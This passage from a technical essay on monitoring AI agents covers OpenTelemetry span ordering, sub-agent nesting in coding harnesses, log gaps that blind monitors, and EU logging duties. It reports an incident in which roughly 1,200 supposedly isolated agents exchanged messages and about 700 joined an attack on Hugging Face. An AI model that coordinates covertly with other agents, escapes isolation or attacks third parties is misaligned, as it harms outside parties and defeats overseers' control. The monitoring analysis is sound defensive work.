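OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK* specifies two built-in ways to export spans, and both export only finished ones. The simple processor passes on each span as soon as it ends. The batch processor collects finished spans and, by default, sends them after five seconds or once 512 are waiting. A parent that waits for its sub-agent ends after it, so the parent's span also arrives later. The refund desk's spans would arrive in this order:

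```
lookup, approve, refund, refunder, confirm, mailer, main
```

If main runs for three days, its span arrives three days after it started. If the process crashes first, the span never arrives.

A stack monitor needs the call before anything that happens inside it. Suppose main calls an approver, which approves order 17 and returns, and main then pays the refund itself. This breaks R5, because the approval belonged to the approver. An auditor who treats each arriving span as a call followed by a return gets the wrong verdict:

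```
what happened       what arrives     monitor for R5
call main
call approver
approve 17          approve 17       bit becomes true
return approver     approver         saves true, restores true
refund 17           refund 17        bit is true: no violation
return main         main
```

The auditor could wait for main's span and then sort everything by start and end times. The verdict would be right, but for a three-day run it would come up to three days late. A ten-second buffer for late events is too short, because the delay lasts as long as the parent runs.

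Every exported span includes its parent's identifier, so the monitor can use that instead of the stack to check R5. The approval's parent is the approver and the refund's parent is main, so the monitor can report the violation when the refund arrives. This requires each tool span to be a direct child of its agent's span. If the harness puts another span in between, it should copy the agent's identifier onto the tool span.

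The identifier isn't enough if an approval also covers sub-agents further down the call chain. Suppose a coordinator gets an approval and calls a payer, which pays a refund. The refund's span records the payer as its parent, but only the payer's own span records the coordinator. The monitor receives that span only after the payer finishes, and until then it can't determine whether the approval covers the refund.

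### Separate start events

The better remedy is to log the start of each span separately. OpenTelemetry requires its software to accept custom processors and to call their `OnStart` function whenever a span starts. A custom processor can immediately send a short record with the span's identifier, its parent and the start time. The monitor then receives the record of a call before the records of the events nested inside it. After a crash, the monitor still has a start record with no matching end record, which shows that the agent never finished. This roughly doubles the number of records.

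This works for an audit but not for a gate, because a gate needs a hook that can stop the call, and `OnStart` shouldn't block the program or raise errors. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) describes suitable hooks in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. One runs before each tool call, and two others run when a sub-agent starts and ends. Their names are copied almost exactly from Claude Code. A monitor attached to these hooks can track the nesting and block a refund.

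Spans can also be lost before they are exported. By default, the batch processor's queue holds 2,048 spans, and any that arrive when it is full are dropped. An export can run for up to 30 seconds before the software cancels it, and the next export has to wait until it ends. If an export hangs for the full 30 seconds, about 68 new spans a second will fill an empty queue.

A single span also holds at most 128 events by default. A harness that records every tool call as an event on one long agent span may lose the calls beyond that number. OpenTelemetry requires a count of the discarded events to be available for export, so a monitor that reads this count can flag that events are missing.

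### How coding agents use sub-agents

Two source-code studies from 2026 provide details about real harnesses. Barbaste and colleagues examined eleven coding agents in versions from July 2026. Nine of them can use sub-agents, although Pi needs an extension:

| Coding agent | Nesting | Parallel sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | sub-agents can start their own | yes |
| Codex CLI | depth tracked | yes |
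| Gemini CLI | one level, plus remote agents | no, one after another within a turn |
| Mistral Vibe | one level | no |
| OpenHands | supported | yes |
| Hermes | one level by default | three by default |
| OpenCode | off by default, no limit if enabled | yes |
| OpenClaw | sub-agents can start their own | yes |
| Pi, with extension | no depth counter | four at once, up to eight tasks |

In most of these, the model starts a sub-agent with a tool call, as in Anthropic's toolkit. OpenClaw and the Pi extension run each sub-agent as a separate process. The Claude Code row is harder to verify because the researchers worked from a circulated copy of its source code. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) studied 13 open-source agents and left out Claude Code because it had no published source. It found that Codex CLI disables the tools for starting further sub-agents at a maximum depth.

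Other systems have no depth limit. In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) describe one such system, their company's coding agent Volt. A sub-agent that delegates work to another sub-agent must declare what it is handing over and what it will still do itself, and the harness rejects the request if it keeps nothing. Ehrlich and Blackman argue that this rule guarantees that delegation will end, and they saw no runaway cases in their tests. The guarantee seems weaker than they claim, since a model writes the declarations and could list a trivial task as the work it keeps. Even if the guarantee holds, the rule sets no maximum depth from which to calculate how much memory a monitor needs.

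### Depth or number

A monitor for parallel agents needs a table row for each open agent, while a single stack needs an entry for each level. If parents stay open while their sub-agents work, every level has at least one open agent, so there are at least as many open agents as levels. With parallel work there can be many more: if main runs three sub-agents and each of those runs three more, 13 agents are open on three levels.

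Codex CLI can also start one sub-agent for each row of a spreadsheet. If 100 of them run at once, the monitor tracks 101 open agents on only two levels. The number of open sub-agents therefore usually adds more to memory use than the nesting depth does, though it still adds less than a kilobyte for a single order.

For R6, one long-running sub-agent may take more memory to monitor than many short ones, because the monitor must store refunds while that sub-agent runs. Both studies examined code rather than usage, so they show which structures are possible but not how many sub-agents a typical session has.

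### What the parent's log omits

In OpenCode, as in Anthropic's toolkit, the parent agent receives only the sub-agent's final text. In Hermes, the parent receives a summary. Volt also keeps a sub-agent's intermediate tool calls out of the parent's context.

OpenHands changed how it handles sub-agents between the versions examined in the two studies. Rombaut describes sub-agents whose events flow through the same stream as the parent's. Barbaste and colleagues found that in the July version, each sub-agent had its own event log and several could run at once. A checker written for the old stream would no longer receive the sub-agents' events after the upgrade, so teams should retest their checkers whenever the harness changes.

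A sub-agent's log can be incomplete too. Codex CLI can give a new sub-agent a copy of the parent's conversation, but it removes the parent's tool calls from the copy. If the parent obtained an approval through a tool call, a checker that reads only the sub-agent's log won't find it.

A "parent" link can mean different things in different systems. In OpenCode, it links a sub-agent's session to the session that started it. When Hermes summarises a long conversation, it closes the current session and continues in a new one, whose "parent" is the closed session. A program that treated every parent link as nesting would mistake one Hermes agent that had summarised its conversation five times for six nested agents.

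Pi stores a session as a tree, so a user can return to an earlier point and continue on a new branch. Going back doesn't undo changes to files, and it wouldn't undo a payment either. If the agent pays a refund and the user then returns to a point before it, the active branch has no record of the refund, even though the money has been sent. A monitor should therefore read all the entries in the order Pi wrote them.

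Some histories don't keep the original content. Rombaut found that Aider, another coding agent, overwrites older messages in its working history with a summary. Volt keeps messages word for word, but for large files it stores only the path. If the file changes later, the path no longer leads to what the agent read.

### An incident with about 1,200 agents

Developers already monitor sequences of actions in running systems. In July 2026, OpenAI published an account of doing this with a long-running model. An incident that same month shows how large the task can become.

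During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

With this many agents, the links between traces matter as much as the events within them. If neither of two agents started the other, parent identifiers don't show that one read what the other wrote. Comparing every pair of traces would take 719,400 comparisons. A better method is to give each message or file an identifier and log which agents wrote and read it. With a 32-byte hash and an 8-byte agent identifier for each item, an index of 70,000 items takes only 2.8 megabytes.

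Vector clocks would also record the order of the exchanges. With 1,200 agents and 64-bit counters, each clock takes 9.6 kilobytes, so attaching one to each of 70,000 messages would take about 670 megabytes. That is a manageable amount of storage, but agents that are supposed to be isolated have no approved channel on which the harness could attach the clocks.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR's findings followed on 26 August. These dates don't show when a monitor could first have raised an alarm, but delays of days or weeks make the time a single check takes seem minor. Shortening a check from one millisecond to a tenth of a millisecond makes no difference if the monitor never receives the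 relevant events or nobody acts on its alarms.

One incident can't establish how often similar incidents happen or how long they usually take to discover. Undiscovered incidents go unreported, so the known delays may be shorter than is typical.

### Legal duties to keep logs

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's credit, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. A refund desk probably isn't a high-risk system.

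Article 19 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to keep the logs it controls. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The coding sessions that Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested had a median size of about 11 megabytes, so a hundred sessions of that size a day would add up to roughly 200 gigabytes in six months.

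These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as ranking applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

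The Act requires logging and human oversight, and it makes deployers monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, but it doesn't require a program to check every event as it arrives. A company could meet the logging duty by storing its logs and opening them only after a complaint. If the complaint comes after seven months, the company may already have deleted the logs.

For most high-risk systems, the Act doesn't prescribe a log format or a list of fields either. So a log may comply with Article 12 but lack the approval identifiers R1 needs or the start events a stack monitor needs for R5.
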